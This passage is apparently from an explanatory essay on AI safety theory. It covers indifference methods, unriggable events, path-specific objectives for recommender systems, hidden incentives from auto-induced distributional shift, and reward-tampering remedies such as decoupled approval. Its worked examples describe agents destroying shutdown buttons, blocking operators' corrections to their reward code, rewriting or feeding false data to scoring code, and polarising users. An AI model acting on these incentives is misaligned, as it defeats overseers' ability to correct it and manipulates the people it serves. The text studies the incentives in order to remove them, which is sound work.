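| Single optimised distribution | Stag | Cooperate | l and r equally often |
| Fixed-point rule | Stag | Defect | l and r equally often |
| Fixed reference policy | Stag or hare | Defect | Whichever action the policy takes less often |

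(Armstrong has the last entry the other way round, but with these payoffs the agent does better by differing from the reference policy.)

The prisoner's dilemma separates the methods that count the agent's influence on B from those that don't. Under ordinary maximisation or a single optimised distribution, changing the agent's behaviour also changes a′, so the agent cooperates. These two methods give different answers in skew coordination, because a single distribution allows two separate draws to differ, while ordinary maximisation uses the same action for both. The paperclip game has the same structure as skew coordination, with a prize of 10, if the agent can only shut down or make 10 paperclips. If it can also destroy the button, it always does so under a single optimised distribution, because that is worth 9 and an even mixture of the other two actions is worth only 5.

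An agent that freely chooses both its action and a′ is thinking wishfully. In the bug example, it reports the bug but assumes the 10 percent chance of shutdown that goes with hiding it. Only the fixed-point rule and the fixed reference policy make the agent accept a′ as something it can't improve, so these two methods agree whenever one action is better whatever B is.

The fixed reference policy and the fixed-point rule can disagree in the stag hunt. With these payoffs, an agent with a fixed reference policy hunts the stag only if that policy does so more than two thirds of the time. The fixed-point rule allows stag, hare or a mixture. Armstrong suggests taking the solution with the highest pseudo expected utility, which here is stag. This sensibly avoids the worse solution, but it also lets some of the agent's influence back in, since the agent may now prefer one solution to another because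 B turns out better under it.

Solutions to the fixed-point rule are the symmetric Nash equilibria of this game, and an equilibrium can leave the players far worse off than coordinating would. *Go hungry with Almost Free Lunches* gives a variant of the prisoner's dilemma in which a player who defects avoids a speck of dust in the eye but sends the other player to a terrible jail. Both players defect, so both go to jail. In the same way, an agent that ignores a channel will accept an enormous loss through it to avoid a trivial one elsewhere.

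### A loss of any size

Armstrong extends skew coordination to show that the loss has no limit. He adds a third action, c, and makes W as large as he likes. The rows give the agent's action and the columns the action assumed to set B:

| | l | r | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| l | −W | W+1 | 0 |
| r | W+1 | −W | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Let W be 1,000. The real utilities on the diagonal are −1,000 for l, −1,000 for r and −1 for c, so an ordinary maximiser chooses c and loses 1. Under the fixed-point rule, the agent chooses l and r equally often. It values this at (−1,000 + 1,001)/2 = 0.5, which is more than the 0 it would expect from c, but it actually loses 1,000 every time.

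No reference policy prevents this. Whatever probabilities r(l), r(r) and r(c) the policy assigns, the values of l and r add up to r(l) + r(r), so at least one of them is worth half that or more. The value of c is −r(c), so the agent never chooses it. Under the other two methods that let a and a′ differ, the agent also chooses l or r.

A reader disputed the example, arguing that two agents who each randomise evenly between l and r expect 0.5 each, which is better than −1. Armstrong answered that there is only one agent, and that the second player is a fiction for taking B out of the calculation. The reader maintained that the setup doesn't rule out independent random bits for the players, though he granted that the methods assume such bits even where they don't exist. One of the two then argued that if this assumption is false, the fault lies with the assumption rather than the methods.

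Each figure is right for a different kind of channel. If B depends only on a prediction of the agent's mixture, like Death's appointment book, the two draws are separate and the agent earns 0.5 on average. People who press a shutdown button respond to what the agent has actually done, so a and a′ are always the same and Armstrong's figure applies.

### Events that the agent cannot rig

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, turn the reference policy into part of the agent's reward. They call an event riggable if the agent's policy can change its probability. An event X is unriggable if, after any history h of actions and observations,

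P(X | h, π) = P(X | h, π′)

for every pair of policies π and π′. The agent may learn about an unriggable event but can't influence it.

Their example is a robot at a concert venue. At the door it gives wristbands to people it takes to be adults, and later it serves drinks at the bar. Half the customers are adults, and two thirds of customers look like the age group they belong to. The robot can ask a customer for identification, but it loses 1 point each time. A human checks 1 percent of the customers it doesn't ask, corrects any wrong wristband decision and deducts 1 point from the robot. At the bar, the robot earns 1 point for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 point for serving someone without.

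If the robot gives wristbands only to people who look like adults, it expects 149/300, or about 0.50, per customer. If it gives one to everybody, it expects 0.99. It therefore gives one to everybody, including the children, because a wristband is a riggable event and the robot can sell more drinks by rigging it.

To fix this, designers can replace the wristband with Y, the event that the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had followed a default policy. Armstrong and O'Rourke use the policy of always asking for identification. This policy performs badly, with an expected reward of −1, but under it only adults get wristbands. The probability of Y is therefore the probability that the customer is an adult, given what the robot has seen. Extra wristbands no longer raise the reward for drinks, so the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults.

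This improves on a reference policy that ignores evidence. In the coin game, the agent can observe how the coin lands but can't change it. If Y is the event that people would press the button under the reference policy, Y is certain on heads and impossible on tails. The agent makes a paperclip on heads and a staple on tails, and earns the full 2.5. It also has no motive to stop updating, because its reward is an ordinary function of the whole history, so it judges a plan by the same standard at every step.

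But Y is not an actual press of the button. In the ten-step game, the agent cannot learn from its own paperclips how the reference policy's coin tosses would have come out, so the chance of Y stays at 1/256 and the agent still ignores the actual button. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that the method does not help people who want to use an event to control the agent in the actual world.

For that purpose they propose counting only cases in which the agent can't affect the event. At the concert, the robot's reward for drinks would count only customers whose identification a human had checked. Those customers' wristbands are always right, and the robot can't change who gets checked or how old they are. Handing out extra wristbands therefore gains it nothing at the bar, but it still serves people who have one and refuses those who don't. If the robot knew that no human had checked a customer,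 this reward would give it no reason to serve or refuse them. The hidden die from the previous section, which occasionally jams or pushes a button, works on the same principle, and the bad bets in that example show how the approach can fail.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also apply the compensating payment when the robot switches from its reward at the door to its reward at the bar, which removes its motive to hand out extra wristbands. They note that the robot would neither gain nor lose by deleting the payment, and suggest leaving a small fraction ε of the new reward uncompensated to make the arrangement more stable. Giving a wristband to someone who looks too young raises the chance of a sale by 0.99 and the expected fine by only 1/300. If ε is more than about 1/297, the robot therefore goes back to giving wristbands to everybody.

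Finally, designers can make an agent act as if an unriggable event Z will never happen. They give it a constant reward c whenever Z happens and its normal reward R otherwise. The expected reward of a policy is then

c × P(Z) + P(not Z) × E[R | not Z].

No policy can change P(Z), so the agent maximises the last factor, as it would if it believed Z was impossible. Its beliefs stay accurate, but it would bet against Z at any odds, since it has nothing to lose when Z happens.

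If Z is the event that no human checks the customer, the robot acts as though a human always will. It expects the human to remove any wristband that a child shouldn't have, so it expects no extra drink sales from giving wristbands to children. Giving a wristband to someone who looks like an adult carries an expected fine of 1/3, while asking for identification costs 1, so the robot judges age by appearance instead of asking.

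This method could fail if the robot could influence whether a human checks. The constant c would then give the robot a reason to cause or prevent Z, just as a fixed score for shutdown gives an agent a reason to cause or prevent a button press. A shutdown button has this problem because an agent that acts as if a press were impossible can usually still cause one.

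## A person on the path and a recommender system

An agent has few ways to affect a shutdown button, which is a single variable, but a system that recommends articles affects its readers every time it shows them one. If it is rewarded for each click, it can learn what interests people or gradually change their interests so that they click more readily. Its designers may want it to follow readers' tastes without shaping them, but it learns and shapes those tastes through the same articles.

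Farquhar and colleagues adapt the fixed reference policy to cases like this. Under their path-specific objectives, an agent counts only the effects of its action that follow causal paths its designers chose, and the designers need a map of the paths before they can choose.

### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a graph without loops in which an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it directly affects. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) divides the variables into decisions the agent makes, utilities whose sum it tries to maximise, and everything else. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent knows that variable's value when it chooses. Once the agent adopts a policy, that policy computes the decision, and the diagram becomes an ordinary causal model in which one can intervene.

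In their recommender example, one path runs directly from posts to clicks, and another runs from posts to the user's opinions and from there to clicks. We can add numbers. Suppose the system shows a user either a series of neutral posts or a series of polarising ones, and the user clicks on the following share of them:

| | Opinions as neutral posts leave them | Opinions as polarising posts leave them |
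|---|---|---|
| Neutral posts | 50% | 40% |
| Polarising posts | 45% | 70% |

Only the 50 clicks for neutral posts and the 70 for polarising posts can actually occur, so an ordinary maximiser shows polarising posts. Polarising posts get more clicks only because they change the user's opinions. If the user saw polarising posts but kept the opinions that neutral posts would have left, the polarising posts would get 45 clicks, fewer than neutral ones.

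Everitt and colleagues use this kind of comparison to define an instrumental control incentive. Let X(d) be the value that a variable X would take if the agent did d, and let U(X(d)) be the agent's utility if X took that value while the agent otherwise followed its actual policy. The agent has an instrumental control incentive over X if

E[U(X(d))] ≠ E[U]

for every optimal policy, given what the agent knows when it chooses. Here X is the user's opinions, d is showing neutral posts, and the two sides are 45 and 70 percent. The system therefore has an instrumental control incentive over the user's opinions.

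Designers can often rule out such an incentive without knowing any numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive over X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through X to a utility. Without such a path, either the action can't change X or X can't change the utility, so replacing X with X(d) makes no difference. They also show how to construct functions that produce the incentive in any diagram with such a path. A path therefore shows that the incentive is possible, but not whether it exists or how strong it would be.

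An earlier definition, in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), was too broad. Under it, an agent has an incentive to control X if it could do better by setting X however it liked. A recommender would therefore have an incentive to control the opinions its users held before they saw any posts, since those opinions affect clicks. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticizes this definition for including events the agent cannot bring about, and replaces it with one limited to what the agent's decision can change.

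### Switching off a path

One could try to remove the incentive by holding the user's opinions at a fixed value, but opinions also change for reasons unrelated to the posts, and the system should be able to keep up with those changes. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) discusses the same difficulty in medicine. A drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin changes how well the drug works. The manufacturer wants to know how effective the drug would be if it no longer caused headaches. Giving every patient the same dose of aspirin would not answer this, because people also get headaches for other reasons and take different amounts. One would need to give each patient the drug and the amount of aspirin that patient would have taken without the drug.

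Pearl calls the result the natural direct effect. If x is the new action, x* is a reference action and Z is the variable in between, it is

E[Y(x, Z(x*))] − E[Y(x*)].

The first term is a nested counterfactual, because it contains one hypothetical inside another. It gives the outcome Y if the action were x but Z took the value it would have had under x*. The natural indirect effect swaps the roles, keeping the action at x* and giving Z the value it would have had under x:

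E[Y(x*, Z(x))] − E[Y(x*)].

With neutral posts as the reference, the direct effect of polarising posts is 45 − 50 = −5 percentage points and the indirect effect is 40 − 50 = −10. The total effect is nevertheless +20, because polarising posts and polarised opinions raise clicks only in combination. In a linear model, the direct and indirect effects would add up to the total. Here, a designer who wants to remove the influence of opinions has to calculate the direct effect itself, because subtracting the indirect effect from the total would give +30 and make the system favour polarising posts even more.

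Pearl extends the idea to diagrams with many paths by leaving some arrows on and switching others off. A variable passes on the value it has under the new action x along arrows that are on, and the value it would have had under the reference action x* along arrows that are off, so it can pass different values to different successors. The path-specific effect is the change in the outcome when the action changes from x* to x in this modified model.

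Farquhar and colleagues turn the path-specific effect into something an agent can maximise. They call the variables that the agent should not use Z, and switch off every arrow through which its action could affect Z, now or later. Apart from a constant, the agent then scores an action a by

V(a) = E[U(a, Z(ā))],

where ā is a default action. In a task with many steps, the agent evaluates one decision at a time and assumes that it will follow its current policy afterwards. With neutral posts as the default, neutral posts score 50 and polarising ones 45, so the system shows neutral posts. With polarising posts as the default, the scores are 40 and 70, and it polarises its users. The default therefore matters as much as Armstrong's reference policy does in the paperclip game.

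This formula improves on setting B to each of its possible values in turn and weighting the results, because the same chance events determine both Z(ā) and the rest of the outcome. The agent therefore keeps any evidence about Z that doesn't depend on its own action. In the coin game with paperclips and staples, it makes the right object each time, as it would under Armstrong and O'Rourke's unriggable events. But Farquhar and colleagues' agent recalculates Z(ā) at every decision from the actual state of the world, so it can also respond to changes it caused earlier.

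### Delicate and stable variables

Farquhar and colleagues recommend leaving out what they call delicate state. A part of the world is delicate if it is both subtle, meaning designers can't easily specify a reward for it, and manipulable, meaning an agent could easily cause harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs may meet both conditions.

A variable can be subtle for several reasons:

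- There may be no ethical ranking of its values, or it may be wrong to write one down, as with political views.
- A ranking may exist, but the designers may not trust themselves to describe it.
- The agent may be able to escape the penalty, for instance by altering the program that computes its reward.
- The law may forbid the agent to pursue the variable. An agent that deliberately moves the price of an asset may be guilty of market manipulation.
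- Designers may want to keep roles separate, much as people ask judges to apply the law without considering the political consequences.

In each case, leaving the variable out of the reward isn't enough. In the recommender example, the reward is for clicks and doesn't include opinions, but the system still changes opinions to get more clicks.

Removing the incentive makes the agent safe only if the variable is also stable, meaning the agent is unlikely to damage it by accident. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a variable to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but survives rough handling. They also give an example from computer security. Requiring users to type "Delete my_repo" before a program deletes their files prevents accidents but doesn't stop an attacker, while a secret password helps against both. Path-specific objectives are most useful for things that withstand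 accidents but not attacks. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically while others try to influence them in many directions.

### Barging

Farquhar and colleagues first test the method on an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gets it there late and earns a reward of 1. A short path beside a river would earn 10, but a person is standing on it. The agent can also shove the person into the river.

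| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward of 1, and the task ends | Reward of 1, and the task ends |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward of 10, and the task ends |
| Barge | The person falls in, reward of 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary maximiser pushes the person into the river and takes the short path, scoring 10 in total. Suppose the designers would subtract 11 for the push if they had thought of it. By this hidden standard, the agent scores 10 − 11 = −1. In such a simple case they could add the penalty to the reward, but the example represents cases where they can't say what the penalty should be.

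The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate and evaluates its plans as though the person will not move. Barging and then taking the short path is worth nothing in this calculation, because the person still blocks the path. The long path is worth 1, so the agent takes it and scores 1 by both standards.

If the person has already fallen in, the agent calculates with the person in the river. The short path is then worth 10, so the agent takes it. To show this, Farquhar and colleagues make the agent act at random 10 percent of the time, so it sometimes barges accidentally.

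| Agent | Behaviour | Average reward | Average after the hidden penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary maximiser | Barges, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific agent | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific agent with 10% random actions | Takes the long path, or the short path if the person is in the river | 1.43 | 0.9 |

Once an accident has happened, the penalty of 11 is unavoidable. The agent then ends up with −1 if it takes the short path and −10 if it takes the long one. An agent that reacts to what has happened therefore does better than one that never uses the short path, even by the standard that forbids barging.

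However, the path-specific agent does nothing to prevent accidents. It would not walk more carefully even if doing so reduced its reward by only 0.01 and made it certain not to knock anyone into the river, because it doesn't count its effect on the person's position. It would also give up the ability to react to a fall for a trivial gain, because while the person is on the path, it plans as though they will always be there. Similarly, the agent in the ten-step paperclip game would stop itself from updating.

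A poor default can also lead the agent to barge. Farquhar and colleagues recommend taking the default from a policy that designers trust. Suppose the designers instead use a policy that picks each of the three actions equally often. After one step, this policy has pushed the person in with probability 1/3. The agent therefore expects at least 10/3 from letting one step pass and then trying the short path, which is more than the 1 it would get from the long path. It can let the step pass by trying the blocked path or by barging. It values these equally, so it may barge even though it gives itself no credit for moving the person.

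### Incentives that a training method hides

The agents above explicitly model the effects of their actions. Many recommenders only learn to predict the next click, and they are trained as though their recommendations had no effect on users. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study what happens when this assumption is false. They call a change that a system causes in its own inputs "auto-induced distributional shift". For example, a recommender could become more accurate by making its users easier to predict, as well as by learning to predict them better.

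Changing users increases the reward only later, so an algorithm that optimizes only the current step's reward usually does not learn to do it. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to change users "hidden" in this case. It still exists, and a different training method can reveal it even if the reward function stays the same.

They test this with a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action:

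| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting adds 0.5 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next. An agent that always defects earns −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates earns 0. The designers want the agent to maximise only its current reward, so it passes the test if it defects, as an agent that ignores a channel does in the bug example.

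Simple learning algorithms passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still optimized only its current reward, but learners that had cooperated in the past tended to have higher rewards, so the selection step could copy them. In large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating.

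Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action brings, also failed in 10 of 30 runs without population-based training's selection step, although only from starting conditions that Krueger and colleagues chose to make failure possible. The learner usually repeats its last action. When it cooperates, it has therefore usually just cooperated and gets a reward of 0, and when it defects, it has usually just defected and gets −0.5. This can make cooperation look about as good as defection. In effect, the learner conditions on its action instead of intervening on it, so it treats cooperating now as evidence that it cooperated before.

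Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. If a learner improves the next step in one copy, the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next. Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of the simple algorithms, but with only 10 learners and selection at every step, the learners still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

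They also built a simulated recommender with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Users of a given type visit more often if the system recommends articles that interest them, and every recommendation makes them more interested in its topic. With population-based training, the system became accurate sooner, but the mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. This was true only of fairly accurate systems. Below about 60 percent accuracy, population-based training was associated with less change than ordinary training. Context swapping did not noticeably slow the changes in this simulation. The copies become less alike over time, so a recommendation that suits the users in one copy may not suit those in another.

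### Recommending articles without credit for changing tastes

Farquhar and colleagues use the same simulation to test path-specific objectives. They run 20 environments for 2,000 steps, with a selection step every 10 steps, and repeat the experiment with 100 random seeds. They treat users' interests as delicate, but not users' loyalty, because they think a system may fairly win loyalty by giving good service. The path-specific objective affects only the selection step. It scores each system on how well it would have done if users' interests had developed as they do under a baseline, and the systems with the best scores are copied.

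They try three baselines. The simplest keeps users' interests as they were at the start. This is close to a proposal by Everitt and colleagues to reward a recommender for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. The second simulates how interests would have changed under random recommendations. The third uses a rule of thumb that each type of user gradually comes to like its favourite topic a little more.

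All three baselines reduced the drift in users' interests by similar amounts compared with ordinary selection, and the one based on random recommendations reduced it slightly more. The systems were about as accurate as before, and loyalty changed about as much. Training took less than 15 percent longer. Context swapping looked better at first because it slowed learning, but it eventually made the systems more accurate and led to more drift.

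Interests always drifted, even when a system picked every article at random, because of how the simulation updates them. It represents the interests of each type of user as a list of numbers, one per topic. When the system shows a topic, the simulation adds 0.003 to that topic's number and then rescales the whole list to a length of 1, which lowers the other numbers slightly.

A user might have interests of 0.8 and 0.6 in two topics. Random recommendations add equally to both on average, so the smaller number grows by a larger proportion and both gradually approach 0.71. If the system always shows the favourite topic, they approach 1 and 0. Farquhar and colleagues measure drift by cosine distance, which is 0 when two lists of interests have the same proportions. Random recommendations would eventually move this user by about 0.01, and always showing the favourite would move them by 0.2.

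An accurate recommender will therefore narrow its users' interests even with no incentive to do so, because it keeps showing them what they already like. The path-specific objective removes only the extra drift that comes from selecting systems because they changed their users. Interests in this simulation are not stable in the sense used earlier.

Krueger and colleagues built these reactions into the simulation, so the experiment can show that removing an incentive reduces drift but not how real readers would respond. It also can't show whether the users were better off. In the barging example, Farquhar and colleagues could check the result against a hidden penalty, but they had no such standard here because they could not say which changes in people's preferences are desirable.

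### Effects that no experiment can measure

A simulation can replay the same events with a different action. In the real world, nobody can both show a person an article and not show it, so designers would have to estimate path-specific effects from experiments on different people. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) proves that this is sometimes impossible, no matter how many experiments one runs.

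In one of their examples, AZT, a drug for AIDS patients, can cause pneumonia. Pneumonia affects survival directly and also leads doctors to prescribe antibiotics, which affect survival too. Suppose we want the effect of AZT on survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT. We then have to use two values for pneumonia, the value it has with AZT for its direct effect on survival, and the value it would have had without AZT for its effect on antibiotics. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness, after a witness who changes their story.

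To see why this is a problem, suppose an app can choose whether to send its users a notification, and has three equally common kinds of user. The table shows two possible worlds, adapted from the pair of models in Avin and colleagues' proof.

| Kind of user | World 1, without notification | World 1, with notification | World 2, without notification | World 2, with notification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
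| A | Ignores the app | Opens it | Opens it | Opens it |
| B | Opens it | Ignores the app | Opens it | Ignores the app |
| C | Opens it | Ignores the app | Ignores the app | Ignores the app |

In both worlds, two thirds of users open the app without a notification and one third open it with one. An experiment can measure these fractions but not what any one user would do in both cases, so it can't tell the worlds apart. A path-specific effect may depend on what each user would do in both cases. A third of users in World 2 would ignore the app with or without a notification, but nobody in World 1 would. Avin and colleagues add an outcome that is bad half the time for these users and never bad for anyone else. The path-specific probability of a bad outcome is therefore 0 in World 1 and 1/6 in World 2.

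They prove that, if independent random factors affect each variable, experiments can identify a path-specific effect exactly when there is no recanting witness. A recommender that acts over several steps will usually have one, because what happens after its first recommendation affects later clicks both directly, along a path that counts, and through the user's later interests, along a path that doesn't. (Farquhar and colleagues state the condition the wrong way round, but their conclusion fits the original theorem.) The standard rules for working out the effects of interventions also don't cover these nested counterfactuals, so Malinsky, Shpitser and Richardson (2019) developed different rules in *A Potential Outcomes Calculus for Identifying Conditional Path-Specific Effects*.

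Designers can still use a simulator, make further assumptions about how the counterfactuals are related, or accept a rough baseline. A rough baseline may make the agent plan badly, but the agent has no instrumental control incentive over Z as long as the assumed value of Z doesn't depend on its action. Farquhar and colleagues add that the usual guarantees that learning will converge also require a baseline that doesn't depend on the agent's current policy. Taylor and Olah's fixed-point rule doesn't meet this condition, because its weights change whenever the agent's behaviour does.

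### Intention and side effects

Farquhar and colleagues describe a path-specific agent as one that does not intend to affect the delicate variable. Following Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), they assume that an agent intentionally influences a variable if it influences that variable and has an incentive to do so. This lets one judge an agent's intentions from its objective and situation, without looking at how it works inside. The ordinary maximiser intends to push the person into the river, but the path-specific agent that barges by mistake does not, even though it then takes the short path.

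An instrumental control incentive can differ from an intention when changing a variable would only lower the system's reward. Suppose polarised opinions made users click less, and neutral posts got more clicks regardless of their effect on opinions. The system would have an instrumental control incentive over opinions, because changing them would lower its reward, but it would show neutral posts even if it ignored opinions. Everitt and colleagues say that an earlier account of intention by Kleiman-Weiner and others (2015) is more refined, because it includes only the variables that determine what the best policy does, but they find it not formal enough.

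The method also relies on designers to name the right variable. They have to divide the world into variables, draw the arrows between them and observe at least part of the delicate ones, which is hard for something like a belief. Deciding what counts as delicate is partly a moral choice. Farquhar and colleagues show that several methods for stopping agents from tampering with their rewards are special cases of this one, so those methods also need someone to choose the protected variable and check that it is stable.

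Even with the right variable, an agent may cause harm that it has no incentive to cause. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a user who would be radicalised by the content they find most interesting. A path-specific recommender gets no credit for radicalising this user, but it always shows the content anyway because it is interesting. The test for instrumental control incentives would not reveal this problem, since the change in the user's views does not help the system reach its goal. Designers can show that a variable is unstable by finding one ordinary behaviour that damages it. Proving that it is stable is much harder, because any behaviour an agent could use to harm it on purpose might also occur in an agent with no such purpose.

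## An agent that can change how it is scored

A recommender can earn more clicks by changing its users. Some agents may also be able to change the program that computes their reward. Designers write this program, called the reward function, to represent a task, so an agent that alters it can collect reward without doing the task. Taylor and Olah's first example of a channel was the source code of such a program. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) describe a similar problem in animals in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. In a 1954 experiment, rats that could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centre of their brains forgot to eat and sleep.

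Suppose an agent's scoring code gives it a reward of 5 for doing its task, and the agent can rewrite the code to give 100 whatever it does. An agent that maximises the reward it will receive rewrites the code. Designers can prevent this by having the agent judge its plans with a reward function that its actions can't change. Several ways of doing so are special cases of path-specific objectives, and they differ mainly in which reward function the agent uses.

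### Judging the future by today's code

An agent that uses current-reward-function optimisation judges future states by the reward function it has now. If Θₜ is the reward function and Sₜ is the state of the world at time t, an ordinary agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over future times, while an agent that uses this method at time k maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ). The current reward code assigns 0 to a future in which the agent has rewritten that code and done no work, and 5 to a future in which it does its task, so the agent does its task.

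But the same reasoning can make an agent resist legitimate correction. Suppose the agent works for two days, and today's code gives a score of 5 for a day spent on job A. The operators have realised that they want job B, so tonight they will correct the code to give 5 for B and nothing for A. The agent can do job A today and leave the code alone. It can do job A and also block the correction, which lowers today's score to 4. Or it can spend today rewriting the code to give 100 tomorrow, after which the agent has no reason to work.

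| How the agent values its plans | Leave the code alone | Block the correction | Rewrite the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the reward it will receive | 5 + 5 = 10 | 4 + 5 = 9 | 0 + 100 = 100 |
| By today's function, expecting its behaviour to change with the code | 5 + 0 = 5 | 4 + 5 = 9 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| By today's function, assuming it will keep following that function | 5 + 5 = 10 | 4 + 5 = 9 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

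In the second row, the agent foresees that it will switch to job B after the correction. Today's function gives job B no credit, so the agent blocks the correction. In the third row, the agent also ignores how changes to the code will affect its own later behaviour, so it has no reason to block the correction, and tomorrow it does job B as the operators want. It expects a score of 10 under today's function but will get only 5, and it accepts the correction because of this error.

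Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a grid world in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The reward function mistakenly rewards rocks, but visiting the user corrects it to reward diamonds. The agent can also stand on certain tiles to change which objects are rewarded. An ordinary agent makes the function reward both objects and collects both. An agent that judges by the current reward function and plans for changes avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks. One that ignores future changes happens to pass the user on its way and then collects diamonds. It has no reason to seek out the user, so it would keep collecting rocks if its route didn't pass the user.

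An agent that ignores future changes also doesn't prepare for them. Suppose packing tools for job B today would lower the value of today's work by 1 and raise tomorrow's from 5 to 8. The agent assumes it will still be doing job A, so it leaves the tools behind. It wouldn't protect its code from an accident either. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two versions depends on whether protecting the function from accidents is more important than letting the user change it.

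The proof that the second version has no incentive to influence its reward function requires that the function affect the world only through the agent's actions. This condition can fail if other people can read the function's code, because the agent might rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate. The proof also requires that the rewards from the current function depend only on the state of the world, not on which reward function the agent will have later.

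Even then, the agent may feed the scoring code false data. If the code gives 5 points for each finished job in a logbook, the agent can forge 20 entries without changing the code, and today's function scores them at 100. Everitt and colleagues discuss a remedy by Hibbard (2012), which applies the reward function to the agent's own beliefs about the world. An agent that has forged 20 entries believes it has finished no jobs, so it scores 0. But the designers then need a reward function that interprets the agent's beliefs correctly, and the agent may exploit any belief that the function misinterprets.

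### The code that would have existed anyway

Counterfactual reward uses the reward function that would have arisen if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. Armstrong and O'Rourke's concert robot used this idea for wristbands.

In the two-day example, the default policy could be to do job A and leave the code and the operators alone. Under that policy, the code would reward job A today and job B tomorrow, so the agent evaluates every option with those two reward functions, even options that would change the code. Leaving the code alone is worth 5 + 5 = 10, blocking the correction is worth 4 + 5 = 9, and rewriting the code is worth 0 + 5 = 5. Packing the tools for job B is worth 4 + 8 = 12, so the agent also prepares for the correction by packing them.

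The remaining incentive is to find out what the reward function would have been. This is often useful, but Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent might interrogate its user by force to learn more about their preferences.

The agent may ignore what people actually do, as with Armstrong and O'Rourke's events. Suppose it discovers a faster way of doing its job that damages the equipment, and the operators change the code to forbid this. Nobody would have made that change under the default policy, so the agent keeps damaging the equipment. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the agent here should also ignore its influence on how it learns its reward function. The operators could then switch it to using the current code, and it would have no reason to stop them.

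### Learning a goal without choosing it

Counterfactual reward is one way to meet a more general condition. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, consider agents that learn their reward function while they are already acting on it. They call the learning process uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can discover but can't change. If μ is the environment the agent is in and h is everything it has done and observed, its probability for a reward function R must satisfy

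P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h),

where the sum runs over the possible environments. The agent's actions can then affect its beliefs about R only by teaching it which environment it is in.

In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer as a goal. A banker earns a reward of 10 and a doctor earns 1. If the child knows that the parents agree but doesn't know which career they favor, the process is uninfluenceable, because the answer is the same whichever parent the child asks. If the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, the process is riggable, because the child can choose the easier goal by asking the mother.

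A riggable process can lead an agent to make choices that are bad by every goal it might adopt. Suppose asking the mother requires a long journey, which lowers the reward to 8 for a banker and 0 for a doctor. The child still goes, because 8 is more than the 1 it would get after asking the father. But whether the goal is to be a banker or a doctor, the child would have done better without the journey.

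Armstrong and O'Rourke required only that the agent be unable to change the probability of an event. Armstrong and colleagues use a game of chess to show that a similar condition on the reward function is too weak. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and it normally earns 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions, so that it will earn 1 if its opponent wins. Each function still has a probability of one half, so the agent hasn't rigged the process. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so if the agent would normally win half its games, the swap raises its expected reward from 0.5 to nearly 1.

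In the scoring example, the process is riggable if the agent's goal is whatever tomorrow's code rewards. It is uninfluenceable if the goal is the job that the operators wanted before they switched the agent on. The agent then gains nothing by rewriting the code, because that doesn't change what they wanted.

An agent that tries to infer such a goal directly has an incentive to gather information but none to change the goal. It never observes the true reward, so it can't check from its own data how people's instructions relate to what they want. The designers have to specify this relation, and Everitt and colleagues point out that it may not hold for instructions the agent has tampered with. The wrong starting beliefs in Carey's examples cause similar failures. Counterfactual reward avoids this problem if the agent can learn how people normally update the code, because it can then predict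 how they would have updated it under the default policy.

### Asking about one action while doing another

Many agents learn by trial and error, repeating actions that received good feedback, rather than planning with an explicit reward function. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) considers agents that learn from a person's approval. The person rates how good an action is, including its long-term effects, so the agent only has to choose the action with the highest immediate approval.

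This doesn't help if the agent can change the rating. Suppose a person rates doing the task at 5 and rewriting the code at 0, but rewriting the code adds 100 to the person's rating. The agent receives 5 for doing the task and 100 for rewriting the code, so it learns to rewrite the code.

Decoupled approval has the agent draw two actions independently from its current policy. It performs one and asks for a rating of the other, and learns only from that rating. Suppose the agent rewrites the code with probability q. The average rating it receives is

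5 + 100q for the task and 0 + 100q for rewriting the code.

Doing the task stays 5 ahead of tampering however often the agent tampers, so the agent learns to do the task. In effect, the method holds the corruption at the level that the agent's current behaviour produces, as the fixed-point rule does with its two separate draws.

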